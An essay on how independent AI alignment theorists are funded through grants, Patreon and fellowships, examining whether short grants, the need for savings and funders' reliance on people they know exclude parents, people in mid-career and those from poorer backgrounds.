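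Abram Demski already had a reputation when he lost his salary at MIRI in 2024. He studies when an AI system that can change itself will preserve properties such as safety, a question he calls "tiling agents". He applied for grants and opened a page on Patreon, where supporters make monthly payments. He didn't expect Patreon to become his main income, but he would have liked it to, because he preferred support from many readers to regularly justifying his work in grant applications.

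He first offered support levels of up to $50 a month. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to make a salary, which seemed a lot for such a small community. After others urged him to ask for more, he added a $500 level, and someone promptly took it. To match the fund's typical theory grant of $5,000 a month, he would have needed 100 supporters at $50 or ten at $500, before fees. Another commenter suggested also applying through Manifund, so that American donors' gifts would be tax-deductible.

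Patreon might suit a theorist with years of published work, and some of Demski's supporters mentioned how much they had learned from his. Patreon offers little to a newcomer who has no readers yet. It also rewards public writing, which fitted Demski's plans because he had felt somewhat burned out by highly secretive research at MIRI and hoped to be more open. A researcher whose best results are confidential has less to show small donors.

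### Universities and part-time work

Some theorists have used a grant to top up a university income. Turner received $31,500 from the fund in 2022 to supplement a research fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Daniel Herrmann received $64,000 in October 2022 so that he could spend less time teaching during a PhD on embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Cole Wyeth received $50,000 in November 2023 for a year of doctoral study on self-modifying AI at the University of Waterloo. About two-thirds of that went to tuition, leaving roughly $17,000 to live on.

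A doctoral student gives up some independence in return for a supervisor, a degree and, usually, several years in one place, which reduces the risk of a sudden gap in funding. The pay isn't necessarily good, and a student on $17,000 a year would struggle to support anyone else.

There are also small jobs within the field. Alex Altair, who received $8,000 from the fund in 2023 to develop a theory of optimisation, later offered to pay someone else to work on agent foundations. *Work with me on agent foundations* advertised a three-month fellowship at $25 an hour for 20 hours a week, or about $6,500 in total. Altair compared the rate to a typical graduate student's pay and conceded it was low for the San Francisco Bay Area. All the terms were negotiable, and there was a decent chance of an extension.

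A half-time fellowship leaves room for another job, which could suit someone who can't afford to give up a salary. But on an earlier project, Altair had found that people took about six weeks to catch up with the research, which would be half of the three-month fellowship. Altair hoped to find someone already closer to the topic, who would probably have done the reading in their own time.

### Who is missing?

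Wentworth wrote to recruit people, Möhn to explain why he had left, and Demski to raise money. Someone who applied once, was rejected and took another job had much less reason to publish an account of it. So these careers show what is possible and some of what can go wrong, but not how common any of it is.

The grant reports, by contrast, cover hundreds of people but don't systematically record anyone's age, children, savings or partner's income. The fund turned down 666 applications in the eleven months to March 2024, and its report for that period gives no breakdown of who sent them. Some successful applicants are missing too. In the second half of 2021, grantees withdrew from three awards worth a total of $102,000 after the fund had approved them. They may have found other funding or a better job, or decided they didn't want to live on a grant.

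Privacy requests also leave gaps in the public record. In the 2023–24 period, 25 of the 141 grantees asked the fund to leave out their names and another 13 asked for no public report, 27% in total. The unreported grants averaged about $41,000, slightly more than the overall average of $38,000, but in the previous period they were smaller than average. We therefore can't assume that the missing grantees are always the poorest.

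None of this evidence covers people who never applied. If short grants do keep people out, most of the effect may well come from people deciding not to apply.

A survey of alignment researchers could fill in some of the missing facts, provided that it separated independent theorists from people with salaries. It would still need a comparison group. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10% of independent theorists have children, compared with 40% of the mathematicians who could do the work. If r is the chance that a parent ends up in the field divided by the chance for a non-parent, then

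r = (0.10 / 0.90) ÷ (0.40 / 0.60) = 1/6.

Parents would be one-sixth as likely as non-parents to become independent theorists. But if the right comparison is with mathematicians in their mid-twenties, and only 10% of them have children, then parents are just as likely as non-parents to do so (r = 1). The survey result is the same in both cases, but the choice of comparison changes the answer to the harder question of whether older mathematicians are absent because of the grants or because they never took an interest in alignment.

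The field's small size also makes r hard to estimate precisely. If a survey reached 40 independent theorists and four had children, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of parents would run from about 4% to 23%. If 40% of the comparison group were parents, r could then be anywhere from about one-sixteenth to just under one-half.

A study that started with people who could have applied for a grant would be more informative. A training programme could ask everyone who finishes it about their savings, dependants and job offers, then check two years later who had applied for a grant, who had received one and who had taken a job instead.

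## Do short grants keep out parents and people in mid-career?

The argument that short grants keep out parents and people in mid-career starts with how a typical 24-year-old differs from a typical 40-year-old. The younger person usually has nobody else to support, gives up a smaller salary, and has longer to recover if the research fails. In the household examples, the sole earner with two children needs three and a half times the single person's savings to cover the same unpaid months, which supports the point about dependents.

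It is uncertain whether people in mid-career have more trouble finding work after a grant ends. A 40-year-old engineer with fifteen years' experience may find a job faster than a graduate who has spent a year on a theory that didn't work. A tenured mathematician is in a worse position, because someone who resigns a permanent post may never get another.

### What people in the field have said

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth gave three reasons why effective altruist causes, including alignment, had recruited mostly undergraduates: students were not already on another path, they were "willing to work for peanuts", and they had not picked up the academic habit of overselling their research. Only the second reason is about money. Wentworth regretted the result, because alignment needs broad technical knowledge, which takes years to acquire.

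Wentworth also thought that conditions had changed because the "Sequences", Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI, were about ten years old, and some of their early readers were probably now postgraduates or adjunct professors with the right skills. They could probably earn more from alignment grants than from their jobs. That was plausible for a part-time lecturer on $45,000, but postgraduates and adjuncts are among the worst-paid people in academia, so it is little evidence that professors or senior engineers would earn more from grants. Since then, the Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate has fallen, halving by early 2024, and the fund announced its closure in 2026.

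A year after Wentworth's post, Wagner (2022), in *Grantees*, asked whether grants were "a viable option at all" for someone in mid-career who wanted a stable home to raise a family in. Wagner asked whether people expected to win a new grant every year until they retired, and whether any funder could commit for longer. If grants were only a stepping stone to a job, Wagner reasoned, people who valued stability should skip them and apply for jobs. But jobs often come with a fixed research agenda, so Wagner wondered whether some organisation should offer "EA Tenure" to people with their own ideas. Wagner also hoped for tips on raising children while doing research on grants.

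Nobody offered any, and the replies were mostly about tax, insurance and job security. Steven Byrnes, the parent who had kept his job until he had funding, wrote that he had always secured a renewal well before the money ran out, but noted that this was a sample of one. Another grantee, Ben Williamson, thought independent work taught skills that could make up for the stress of insecurity, but conceded that this was easier for him to say because he had few responsibilities beyond his own wellbeing.

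Ulrik Horn, the parent of two who had decided that fear of grants was irrational, expected to find a new job that would cover "my portion of my family's expenses", which suggests a second income in the household. The experience of Byrnes and Horn is encouraging for parents who can keep a salary until a grant is certain or find a new job quickly, but not for a sole earner whose specialist skills few employers want.

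### What entry programmes ask of a parent

Many newcomers begin with a fellowship, which pays for a few weeks or months of research, often under a mentor. The largest programme here is MATS, which has more than 600 alumni and includes a theory track. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives the terms for winter 2027. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) describes a fellowship in applied mathematics for alignment that selects people for mathematical strength. Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, recruits researchers from fields such as mathematics, philosophy and neuroscience. It announced its first winter fellowship under its old name (PIBBSS, 2026). Two smaller programmes are remote. Dovetail (2026), Alex Altair's agent foundations group, runs one, and AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026) describes the other.

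| Programme | Length | Place | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | Berkeley or London, sometimes remote | $19,200, plus housing and travel |
| Iliad | 3 months | London | $6,000 a month for travel and housing |
| PIBBSS | About 3 months | Cape Town | $3,000 a month, plus housing and a return flight |
| Dovetail | 10 weeks | Remote, UK residents only | £30 an hour |
| AE Studio | 8 weeks | Remote | $12,000 |

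The residential programmes are generous for a single person. MATS provides housing and weekday lunches and dinners, so a fellow without dependants could save most of the stipend. A parent still has to pay for the family home. The sole earner with two children in the earlier examples spends about $19,400 in twelve weeks, slightly more than the MATS stipend before tax.

MATS, Iliad and PIBBSS do not list childcare among the costs they cover. If the parent who stays behind needs another 15 hours of childcare a week at $25 an hour (an illustrative figure), twelve weeks of it would cost $4,500, nearly a quarter of the MATS stipend. Bringing the family is also difficult. *PIBBSS Fellowship 2026-2027 ($3,000 stipend)* describes the accommodation in Cape Town as a private bedroom, possibly in a shared flat (Ogar, 2026).

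Parents also need notice. Iliad (2026) announced extra cohorts, and applications for one of them closed on 31 August for a fellowship that began in early October. That left about five weeks to get a decision, arrange leave and reorganise the school run. The MATS schedule is more manageable, with offers sent in early to mid-November for a programme that starts on 19 January.

At MATS, whether someone can work remotely depends mainly on the mentor, and many mentors are open to it, especially for people with "family or other obligations". Exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities can work just 20 hours a week for half the stipend. But a parent has to ask for these arrangements and cannot count on getting them. Someone who is unsure they are exceptional may not apply, and the programme's figures would not include them.

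But a residential fellowship can lead to work at home. MATS offers a six- to twelve-month extension at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of the fellows who apply receive it. They can work remotely if their mentor agrees. A parent who can manage the first twelve weeks therefore has a good chance of being funded for longer than most of the named theorists were by a single Long-Term Future Fund grant.

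Dovetail's terms show that an entry programme for theorists doesn't have to be residential. The work is entirely mathematical, and fellows can do it half-time around another job. They meet two to five times a week, mostly online. In early 2026, PIBBSS and Iliad ran a six-week residency that people could attend in London or remotely. According to *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025), it paid between $6,000 and $15,000 depending on seniority, so an experienced mathematician could earn more than a student.

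The new MATS Residency is the offer best suited to people in mid-career. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes 6 to 24 months of work on the researcher's own agenda, with a salary of $155,000 to $285,000, health insurance and a pension. Residents must spend at least a third of their time in an office in London, Berkeley or Washington. MATS will contribute up to $25,000 towards relocation, including eligible costs for a partner and children.

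The Residency is closer to a job than to a stipend-level grant, and it takes at most 30 people a year across all of AI safety. One of its tracks is for established researchers moving from other fields, including academics considering a sabbatical. MATS (2026) planned to make final offers for the first intake in late December 2026, so it will be some time before anyone knows how many parents or theorists it attracts.

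### Parents in other research careers

Nobody seems to have counted how many alignment theorists are parents. The best data on how parenthood affects research careers come from scientists and academics, most of whom have salaries and so face easier financial conditions than independent theorists.

Erin Cech and Mary Blair-Loy (2019) used national survey data to follow American scientists and engineers who were childless and working full-time in 2003. The data run to 2010, according to CRG-STEMM, the research group behind the study. *The Cultural and Social Challenge of Promoting the Professional Value of Motherhood* reports that 43% of mothers and 23% of fathers left full-time work in science and engineering after their first child. Mothers left sooner. Within three years, 42% of mothers and 15% of fathers had left, according to Plant Services' *Why a career in STEM is especially difficult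 for parents*.

Mothers were also more likely than fathers to go part-time or stop paid work, according to Inside Higher Ed. UC San Diego's *STEM Career v. Parenting?* notes that few of the parents who left had returned by the time their children reached school age.

Some of these people would have left without having a child, so 43% and 23% overstate the effect of parenthood. But the study still shows that many parents leave full-time science even with an ordinary salary. If parents turn out to be scarce among independent theorists, short grants may not be the reason. Cech and Blair-Loy recommended well-paid part-time jobs and a route back to full-time work, and a half-time grant could provide something similar.

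Parenthood also affects the output of people who stay. Allison Morgan and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,064 tenure-track academics in computer science, history and business in the United States and Canada. Mothers published less in the years after a birth, and this accounted for most of the gap between women's and men's output. Parents overall still published slightly more than people without children. *The academic motherload* (2021) estimates that mothers would need about five years of work to make up the difference that opens after childbirth.

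Much of the difference between mothers and fathers may come from who looks after the children. *The relationship between parenting engagement and academic performance* (Derrick, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 10,445 scientists with children. Fathers who took the lead in childcare had losses similar to those of mothers who did, but fewer fathers took the lead. Under 1% of the scientists contacted gave usable answers, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits the finding in *How parenthood contributes to gender gaps in academia* (Zheng, Yuan and Ni, 2022) that childless men and women do not differ significantly in output.

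More recent work is less clear about output. Ruberto, Alesci and colleagues (2026), in *Parenthood and care in academia*, combined earlier studies and found that the results varied too much for an average to be meaningful. In their own survey, parenthood had no robust link with papers per year once they allowed for age, income, working conditions and caring duties. Parents who did much more of the childcare than their partners reported larger productivity losses, but that analysis covered only about 100 people. Such studies also miss parents who have left academia, whose work may have suffered most.

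A temporary loss of output matters more to someone on a short grant. A researcher who loses four months of work after a birth loses a third of a one-year grant, but only a fifteenth of a five-year contract. Universities can give a new parent more time before a tenure decision, but a theorist on a one-year grant has to apply for the next one with eight months of work to show, unless the funder makes allowances.

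The problem is greater for mothers who need time to recover from childbirth. *The best time to become a parent* (Gorodetskaya, Vitali and colleagues, 2026) notes that employed mothers in Italy get five months of paid leave. A self-employed theorist who took the same leave during a twelve-month grant would have to spend five-twelfths of the money on time away from research or find five months' living costs elsewhere.

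### Do insecure researchers put off having children?

Gorodetskaya and colleagues surveyed 2,262 academics at Italian universities to study how a secure job affects the decision to have children. They reconstructed when each person had finished a PhD, gained a permanent post and had children. After adjusting for age, field and when people finished their PhDs, tenured men had 62% higher odds than untenured men of having a first child in a given year. Tenured women had 44% higher odds than untenured women, but the difference was clear only among those who had tenure before 35. Tenure made no significant difference to having a second child.

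This doesn't prove that tenure causes people to have children, since those who want a family may work harder to find a permanent post first. The survey also left out people on grant-funded contracts and people who had quit academia, the groups most comparable to independent theorists. But the result is consistent with people waiting for job security before they start a family.

If short grants lead people to put off having children, a field that relies on them could have few parents without turning any away. A 29-year-old who takes a grant and delays having children would appear in a survey as childless, just like a colleague who never wanted any. The field loses that person later if they leave for a permanent job in order to have a child. Women face this decision sooner because their fertility declines earlier. A woman who starts on one-year grants at 30 might need four renewals in a row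 before she reaches the age at which tenure stopped making a clear difference in the Italian study.

*Scientists Want More Children* (Ecklund and Lincoln, 2011) found that, among faculty at top American universities, having fewer children than they wanted reduced life satisfaction more for men than for women. Graduate students and postdocs who had fewer children than they wanted because of their careers were also more likely to plan to leave science altogether.

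Short contracts alone evidently don't drive everyone out of research. *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts* (Menard and Shinton, 2022) cites an estimate that a third of university researchers in the UK have spent more than ten years on temporary contracts. But these researchers have an employer, and so have sick pay and parental leave that a self-employed grantee lacks. Short contracts may be harder to bear without those benefits.

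### Why a parent might prefer a grant

A theorist with a grant can choose their own hours and live anywhere with an internet connection. An academic career may require several moves between cities or countries, which is hard for someone with a working partner and children in school. For family reasons, Richard Möhn did not want to move, and a grant let him work on alignment where he already lived until the funding ended.

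Flexible hours can also save money. A parent who collects the children at three and finishes work in the evening might avoid ten hours a week of after-school care. At $20 an hour over 40 school weeks, that saves $8,000, about a sixth of what remains of a $60,000 grant after federal taxes. Parents of babies save much less because few people can check a proof while looking after a one-year-old, so these parents may need nearly as much childcare as employees do.

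These advantages come from self-employment, so a three-year grant would provide them as well as a one-year grant. They are a good reason to expect some parents among independent theorists, but they don't show that short grants are harmless. They also make the total effect hard to predict, because grants could deter sole earners with small children while attracting parents with teenagers and an earning partner. A count of all parents wouldn't show either effect.

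### Is the field young because it is new?

People with earlier careers do become alignment theorists. Byrnes did, and Brian Porter had a grant to move from academic philosophy into alignment theory. These cases show that people in mid-career aren't kept out entirely, but the typical alignment theorist could still be young for reasons unrelated to grants.

A field that grows quickly by recruiting students will be young even if nobody leaves before retirement. Suppose everyone joins at 24 and retires at 65. If the field doubles every three years, the average age of its members settles at about 28, because most of them joined recently. If it doubles every ten years, the average is about 36. That eight-year difference could exist even if both fields treated parents identically. Wentworth's first reason, that students are not already on another path, would produce a young field at any level of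 pay.

Higher pay might therefore do little to bring older people into the field if recruiters kept looking in the same places. A 45-year-old mathematician who has never heard of agent foundations won't consider a grant to work on it, however much it pays. Wentworth's hope that readers of the Sequences would enter the field as postgraduates and adjuncts was about interest as well as money, because those readers had already learned about the problem when they were younger.

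Comparing people of the same age who joined at the same time would help show whether short grants drive parents out or the field is young only because most people joined recently. If theorists on grants leave in their early thirties, around the birth of a first child, while salaried alignment researchers with new babies stay, short grants are a likely cause. If both groups stay at similar rates and recent growth explains the field's youth, its average age will rise as growth slows, even if grants still last a year.

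## Does it take savings or family money to try?

A theorist can get through months without pay by spending savings from a technology job, getting help from a partner or parents, or living off a fortune. No survey seems to record how many independent alignment theorists had any of these when they started. The evidence consists of household budget calculations, a few personal accounts and comparisons with other careers.

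### What savings, family and wealth pay for

Savings mainly pay for the unpaid start. Under the savings formula, a single person who spends $2,000 a month needs $20,000. To illustrate, an engineer who saves $80,000 a year would have that in three months, while a postdoctoral mathematician who saves $500 a month would need more than three years. If trying depends on having savings, the field will get more people who have worked in software and fewer who spent the same years proving theorems. The concern is more about talent than fairness, since the engineer earned the money.

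A partner's pay reduces the amount a theorist has to save before starting. Unlike savings, which run out, it also continues through every later gap in the theorist's own income.

Parents can make a large difference without paying anything. When each attempt to renew a grant has only a 50% chance of success, a cautious amount of savings for the single person rises to $44,000. Someone who could move back in with their parents can reasonably start with $20,000, so having that option is worth $24,000 in savings even if they never use it. A colleague with the same savings but no such option takes a much bigger risk, though a survey of savings would show them as equally well off. This advantage is the hardest to defend as fair, because people do nothing to earn it.

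Living without any grants takes far more money. The table is based on a common rule of thumb for retirement, that a person can spend 4% of their wealth each year.

| Monthly spending | Savings for ten unpaid months | Wealth needed to live without grants |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $20,000 | $600,000 |
| $4,100 | $41,000 | $1.23 million |
| $7,000 | $70,000 | $2.1 million |

Someone with that much money can spend ten years on a problem that no funder likes. They don't compete with poorer researchers for grants, which may leave more money for others. But if only rich people can afford to work on ten-year problems, they choose which of those problems get any attention, whether or not their ideas are more original than other people's.

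### Runway, or getting rich first

One software engineer who hoped to work on alignment considered becoming independently wealthy first, but thought it would take too long if human-level AI was coming soon. The engineer planned to apply for jobs and grants instead, with a PhD as the fallback. That choice makes sense because someone saving $80,000 a year would need about seven months to save $44,000 but about fifteen years to save $1.23 million, before any investment returns.

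Someone with a long runway can still doubt whether they suit the work. One reader of John Wentworth's guide to independent research had just resigned with about three years of runway but still called the move "a huge gamble". The reader considered trying research for eight weeks before applying for a grant. Wentworth suggested 12 to 16 weeks, which would cost a single person spending $2,000 a month up to about $7,400. Another reader was very unhappy in academia but was "still waiting on my social, political, and financial safety nets" before doing anything brave.

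A grantee of the Long-Term Future Fund in Oxford had savings and spent very little. After leaving a job at a start-up, the grantee spent about a year out of work, looking into alignment groups and taking holidays in the fields around the city with a sleeping bag. The fund then paid the whole grant at once, about £40,000 for six months, which was as much as the grantee's life savings. The grantee's first reaction was anger, because the sum made all that thrift look pointless.

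Others who saved for a year before applying could have found that grants had become scarce. In 2021 Wentworth wrote that the fund complained of too few good projects to pay for. By early 2024 it was turning down four in five applications.

Steven Byrnes kept his full-time job until he had funding. He took up alignment around March 2019 and began looking for a grant around June 2020. A sole earner who spends $7,000 a month would have needed $105,000 to cover those fifteen months without pay. Byrnes found serious hobbies of this kind exhausting alongside a full-time job and children. The Long-Term Future Fund then rejected him, with advice that he found hard to follow in his spare time. His application reached other people, and a different funder offered him a grant a few months later.

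### Do former AI company employees pay for their own research?

Shares in AI companies could support a theorist for a long time. Someone who leaves an AI company with $1 million after tax could spend $4,100 a month for 20 years, even if the money earned nothing. If they keep it in the company's shares, though, their income depends on the success of a company whose risks they may be studying. They may also have to wait to sell if the company is private, because its shares don't trade on a stock exchange.

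There seems to be no public account from 2025 or 2026 of a former AI company employee living on equity while working on alignment theory. The nearest case is Richard Ngo's gift to Sahil, which came from Ngo's equity and paid for Sahil's theoretical work. There may be self-funded theorists who go unnoticed because they don't need to apply for grants or ask for donations.

### Academics and inventors from better-off families

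Professors are much more likely than other people to have highly educated parents. In *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty*, Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues (2022) surveyed 7,204 tenure-track academics in the United States across eight fields, including computer science and physics but not mathematics. Of those who answered, 22.2% had a parent with a PhD, compared with under 1% of American adults around the time the academics were born. After adjusting for the difference between counting individuals and counting families, Morgan and colleagues estimate that professors are 12 to 25 times as likely as the general population to have a parent with a PhD. Professors are also about twice as likely to have one as other people with PhDs are.

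The difference in income was much smaller. The median professor grew up in an area where household income was 23.6% above the national median. The true gap in family income may be wider, because area figures don't capture differences between neighbours. Also, only about 15% of the academics contacted gave their parents' education. But the contrast suggests that having parents who know how academia works matters a good deal, apart from their money. Professors who had a parent with a PhD also reported more parental support for their careers, at 4.5 on a five-point scale compared with 3.9 for the rest.

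Older data on individual families show a stronger link with family income. Abramitzky, Greska and colleagues (2024), in *Climbing the Ivory Tower*, traced 46,139 academics who worked at American universities between 1900 and 1969 to their childhood census records, and estimated each father's income mainly from his occupation. About half the academics came from the richest fifth of families and under 5% from the poorest fifth.

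Mathematics was more open to people from modest backgrounds than most of academia. About 40% of mathematicians came from the richest fifth of families, compared with about 60% of academics in the humanities. Abramitzky and colleagues found that fields relying more on quantitative than verbal skills tended to be more open in this way. If this carries over to alignment, people from modest backgrounds may find it easier to enter the proof-based side of the field than the philosophical side. But 40% is still twice an equal share, and the data are more than half a century old.

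Inventors also come disproportionately from rich families. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patents to tax records and found that children of the richest 1% were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Early test scores explained relatively little of the gap. Children who grew up around inventors were more likely to invent, and tended to work in the same kinds of technology. This suggests that exposure matters as well as family money. A child with no mathematician or programmer nearby may never learn that a field like agent foundations exists.

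All these comparisons include people who never got the necessary training. People who already have a PhD are a better match for possible theorists, and *The Class Gap in Career Progression* (Stansbury and Rodriguez, 2026) follows such people through a large American survey from 1993 to 2021. Among people who had studied the same field at the same university, it compares those who were the first in their families to graduate from college with those who had a parent with a graduate degree below a PhD, such as a law or business degree.

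The two groups were about equally likely to get tenure. In the sample, 27% had tenure, and the estimated difference between the groups was 0.2 percentage points. The data rule out a gap of more than one point. But among those with tenure, the first-generation graduates were 10% less likely to work at a top research university and earned 3% less.

Money does not seem to explain that difference. In a summary of the work, Stansbury and Rodriguez report that the gap stayed the same when they allowed for student debt or distance from home. Research output accounted for at most two-fifths of the gap in university rank. They suspect the rest comes largely from contacts and knowing academia's unwritten rules.

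So coming from a less educated family does not seem to push people with PhDs out of academia, but academics usually get a salary. An independent theorist has to get through months without one, so a lack of money could matter more. The survey also leaves out people who gave up before finishing a PhD.

### Is it the cash or the upbringing?

Rich parents can pass on money, pay for good schools and introduce their children to useful people. A simple comparison of rich and poor families can't separate these effects. Economists have tried to separate them for people starting businesses, who, like independent theorists, give up a wage for an uncertain income.

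Using a long-running survey of American households, Erik Hurst and Annamaria Lusardi (2004) found little sign that most would-be business owners lacked the cash to start. *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship Revisited* (Fairlie and Krashinsky 2012) describes their result: the rate of starting a business was almost the same from the 1st to the 95th percentile of wealth and rose sharply only above that. If lack of cash were a common obstacle, the rate should have risen with wealth below the 95th percentile too.

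People who inherit large sums usually had rich parents all along, and many know the money is coming, so it is hard to use inheritances to test the effect of cash alone, even though they arrive in adulthood. Hurst and Lusardi found that people who would inherit only in the future were also more likely to start a business before the money arrived. They couldn't yet live on that money, so at least part of the link between inheriting and starting a business must come from something else about their families, or from the confidence of expecting an inheritance.

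Fairlie and Krashinsky argued that the flat pattern was misleading because it mixed people who had lost a job with people who hadn't. In their sample from the same survey, 8.8% of those who had lost a job became self-employed, compared with 2.7% of the others. People who had lost a job were also poorer on average, so including them raised the rate of new businesses among poor households and hid the effect of having little cash. Within each group, the rate generally rose with wealth.

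They also treated rises in house prices as a windfall. In data covering many American cities from 1993 to 2004, more people became self-employed where prices had risen unexpectedly, even after allowing for changes in the local economy. The effect was not limited to the richest homeowners. Hurst and Lusardi had found no such effect, but had compared only broad regions.

Lottery prizes come closest to an experiment because luck decides their size, so people who win large and small amounts should have had similar upbringings. *Liquidity Constraints, Cash Windfalls, and Entrepreneurship* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) linked lottery winners in Taiwan to business records. It compared winners of large prizes with winners of small ones, and people who had already won with people who would win later. For someone without a business, a prize above about $50,000 raised the chance of starting one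 by 1.5 percentage points. The increase came mainly from people who had earned well but had no savings they could easily spend.

That prize is about the size of a one-year grant, and the people who responded to it resemble an engineer who spends most of a good salary. The effect is small, but most lottery players have no plan to start a business. The same sum could change more decisions among people who already want to do alignment theory.

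Age also affects what people do with a windfall. *The Opposing Effects of Wealth on Younger and Older Entrepreneurs* (d'Astous, Mikhed and colleagues, 2025) matched lottery winners in a Canadian province to tax records. Winners aged 21 to 54 tended to move from wages into owning a business, while those aged 55 to 64 tended to give up their businesses and retire. Extra money could therefore help a 40-year-old mathematician become independent but encourage a 60-year-old to stop work.

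Spain's Christmas lottery often gives prizes to thousands of households in one place. In *How Do Cash Windfalls Affect Entrepreneurship?*, Bermejo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found more start-ups and self-employment in the winning regions. Some of the new businesses may have opened because winners had more to spend locally. The effect was strongest in industries that rely on outside finance, so it may be weaker among theorists, who need no premises or stock.

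### What a theorist needs the money for

Fairlie and Krashinsky use a standard model of starting a business, by David Evans and Boyan Jovanovic, that helps to show how a theorist differs from other self-employed people. Leaving out luck, a person's income is

- in a job: w + rA
- in a business: θkᵅ + r(A − k)

Here w is the wage, A is the person's savings and r is the interest rate. The business earns more if the owner has greater ability (θ) or puts in more capital (k), and α determines how much each extra dollar of capital adds. Savings add rA to income in both wage work and business, so wealth doesn't affect the choice for someone who can borrow freely. It matters only if lenders limit k based on what the person already owns.

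A theorist needs little more than a laptop, so a limit on k would hardly matter. But the model has no delay between starting work and being paid, and a theorist has to pay for food and rent in the meantime. If C is the amount they can borrow or get from family, they can start only if

A + C ≥ E × u,

where E × u is the cost of the unpaid months before a first grant, as in the savings formula. For six months at $2,000, that is $12,000. Someone who falls short can't start, however able they are. Someone with more than enough gains some protection against a late or failed application, but another $50,000 doesn't make their proofs any better.

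Theorists should therefore be rare among people with very little money and no family help. Among everyone else, wealth should have much less effect on who tries, though trying might become more common again among people rich enough to do without grants. Hurst and Lusardi's finding of little change across the middle of the wealth range fits this pattern, as does the Taiwanese result for people without savings.

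Upbringing probably has more influence on who learns enough mathematics and hears about alignment, while lack of cash probably matters later, when a trained person has to wait for a grant. The evidence on upbringing covers tens of thousands of academics and shows large differences. The evidence on cash isolates cause and effect better, but it comes from people opening businesses and mostly shows modest effects.

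A survey of theorists' savings could easily miss the effect of savings on who tries independent work, for the same reason Fairlie and Krashinsky gave for businesses. Some theorists, such as Abram Demski and Adam Shimi, turned to grants when they had no job. People in that position may try independent work with little savings because they have no wage to give up. If many theorists started this way, theorists could be no richer than their peers, even though a lack of savings keeps other people in jobs they would like to leave.

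## Do grants go to people the funders already know?

Funders often already know the people they give grants to. In 2020 Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, posted a draft conflict-of-interest policy for comment. According to the draft, *Request for Feedback*, the managers expected "a significant fraction" of their grants to go to people or organisations they already had a relationship with. Nobody seems to have published the actual share.

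Habryka also had a rough model of how people won grants for alignment research. As John Wentworth summarises it in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, an applicant usually needed one of three things:

1. an application that clearly shows they understand the alignment problem and have a genuine research strategy
2. a reference from someone the fund managers know and trust
3. writing online that shows the same understanding, such as posts on LessWrong

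### What it costs to become known

A clear application takes the least time of these, about a day to write, but Wentworth thought clear applications were rare. Habryka wished applicants would pretend they were sending him an email about their plans, but many wrote as if applying for an academic grant. A mathematician used to writing formal proposals could easily make that mistake, while someone with a friend at the fund would know to write informally.

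Wentworth guessed that most people got paid if they could say clearly what the field's most important problems were and how they would solve them. If so, a stranger with good ideas had a fair chance in 2021. But Wentworth had already won several of the fund's grants, and money was plentiful that year.

Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on online writing. They need time to read earlier work, settle on a strategy and explain it with examples. Three months of this costs the single person in the earlier examples $6,000 and the sole earner with two children $21,000. Anyone can post from anywhere, but experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them. These researchers are much more likely to comment if the writer messages them to ask for feedback, which is free but takes some confidence.

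People mostly get references by working or spending time with researchers. Posting online also leads to contacts eventually, though Wentworth warned that this is slow, especially for people outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone with enough money can speed this up by living near the researchers whose references count. At the illustrative living costs used earlier, three months in San Francisco cost $8,100 more than three months in a cheap city. MATS fellows get much the same contact and are paid for it, but they have to be admitted first.

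### How often do applications succeed?

The Long-Term Future Fund has published enough figures to track its acceptance rate over several years. Asya Bergal, who became its chair in February 2021, gave the 2019 figures in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (2021) and later ones in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. The table adds two other programmes for comparison. ACX Grants, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, funds projects in many fields, including alignment and asteroid-hunting. Its figures come from *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

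| Programme | Applications | Funded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, April 2019 | 91 | 13 | 14% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% |
| Alignment Project, first round | More than 800 | 60 | Under 8% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |

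The 30% is lower than the 37.4% Bergal and colleagues reported for a slightly longer period, perhaps because some recent applications were still waiting for a decision. Many applications never had a serious chance. Zhang and colleagues reported a rate of 23.7% for 2023–24, leaving out applications the fund turned down on a first look. The Alignment Project invited only 101 of its applicants to submit a full proposal, and AISI funded 60 of those.

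None of these programmes reports separate acceptance rates for strangers and acquaintances, and the overall rate could hide a large difference. Suppose a fund knows a fifth of its applicants and accepts 60% of them, but only 10% of everyone else. Its overall rate is 20%, and 60% of its grants go to people it knows. That wouldn't prove favouritism, because the managers may have got to know some of those people through their good work.

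People who don't know the funders may also underestimate their chances. One of the fund's managers gave rough totals for 2023 of 196 grants from about 911 applications. Someone considering applying replied that they would have guessed a success rate ten times lower. A person who expects a 2% chance has little reason to spend three months preparing. Someone whose friends hold grants is less likely to make that mistake.

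### Why funders rely on people they trust

A theorist at the start of a career has few results to judge. A finished proof is hard to check, and a plan to look for one is harder to assess, particularly for managers who worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week. A reference from someone who has spent months with the applicant is a quick source of information. In its *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the fund explained a grant to Shahar Avin, who studies AI strategy, by citing his past work and recommendations from "multiple people we trust".

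References also offer some protection against people who only present well. Applicants have a strong incentive to promote themselves, and a fluent writer can make a weak idea sound deep, but a former colleague will know whether an applicant finishes what they start.

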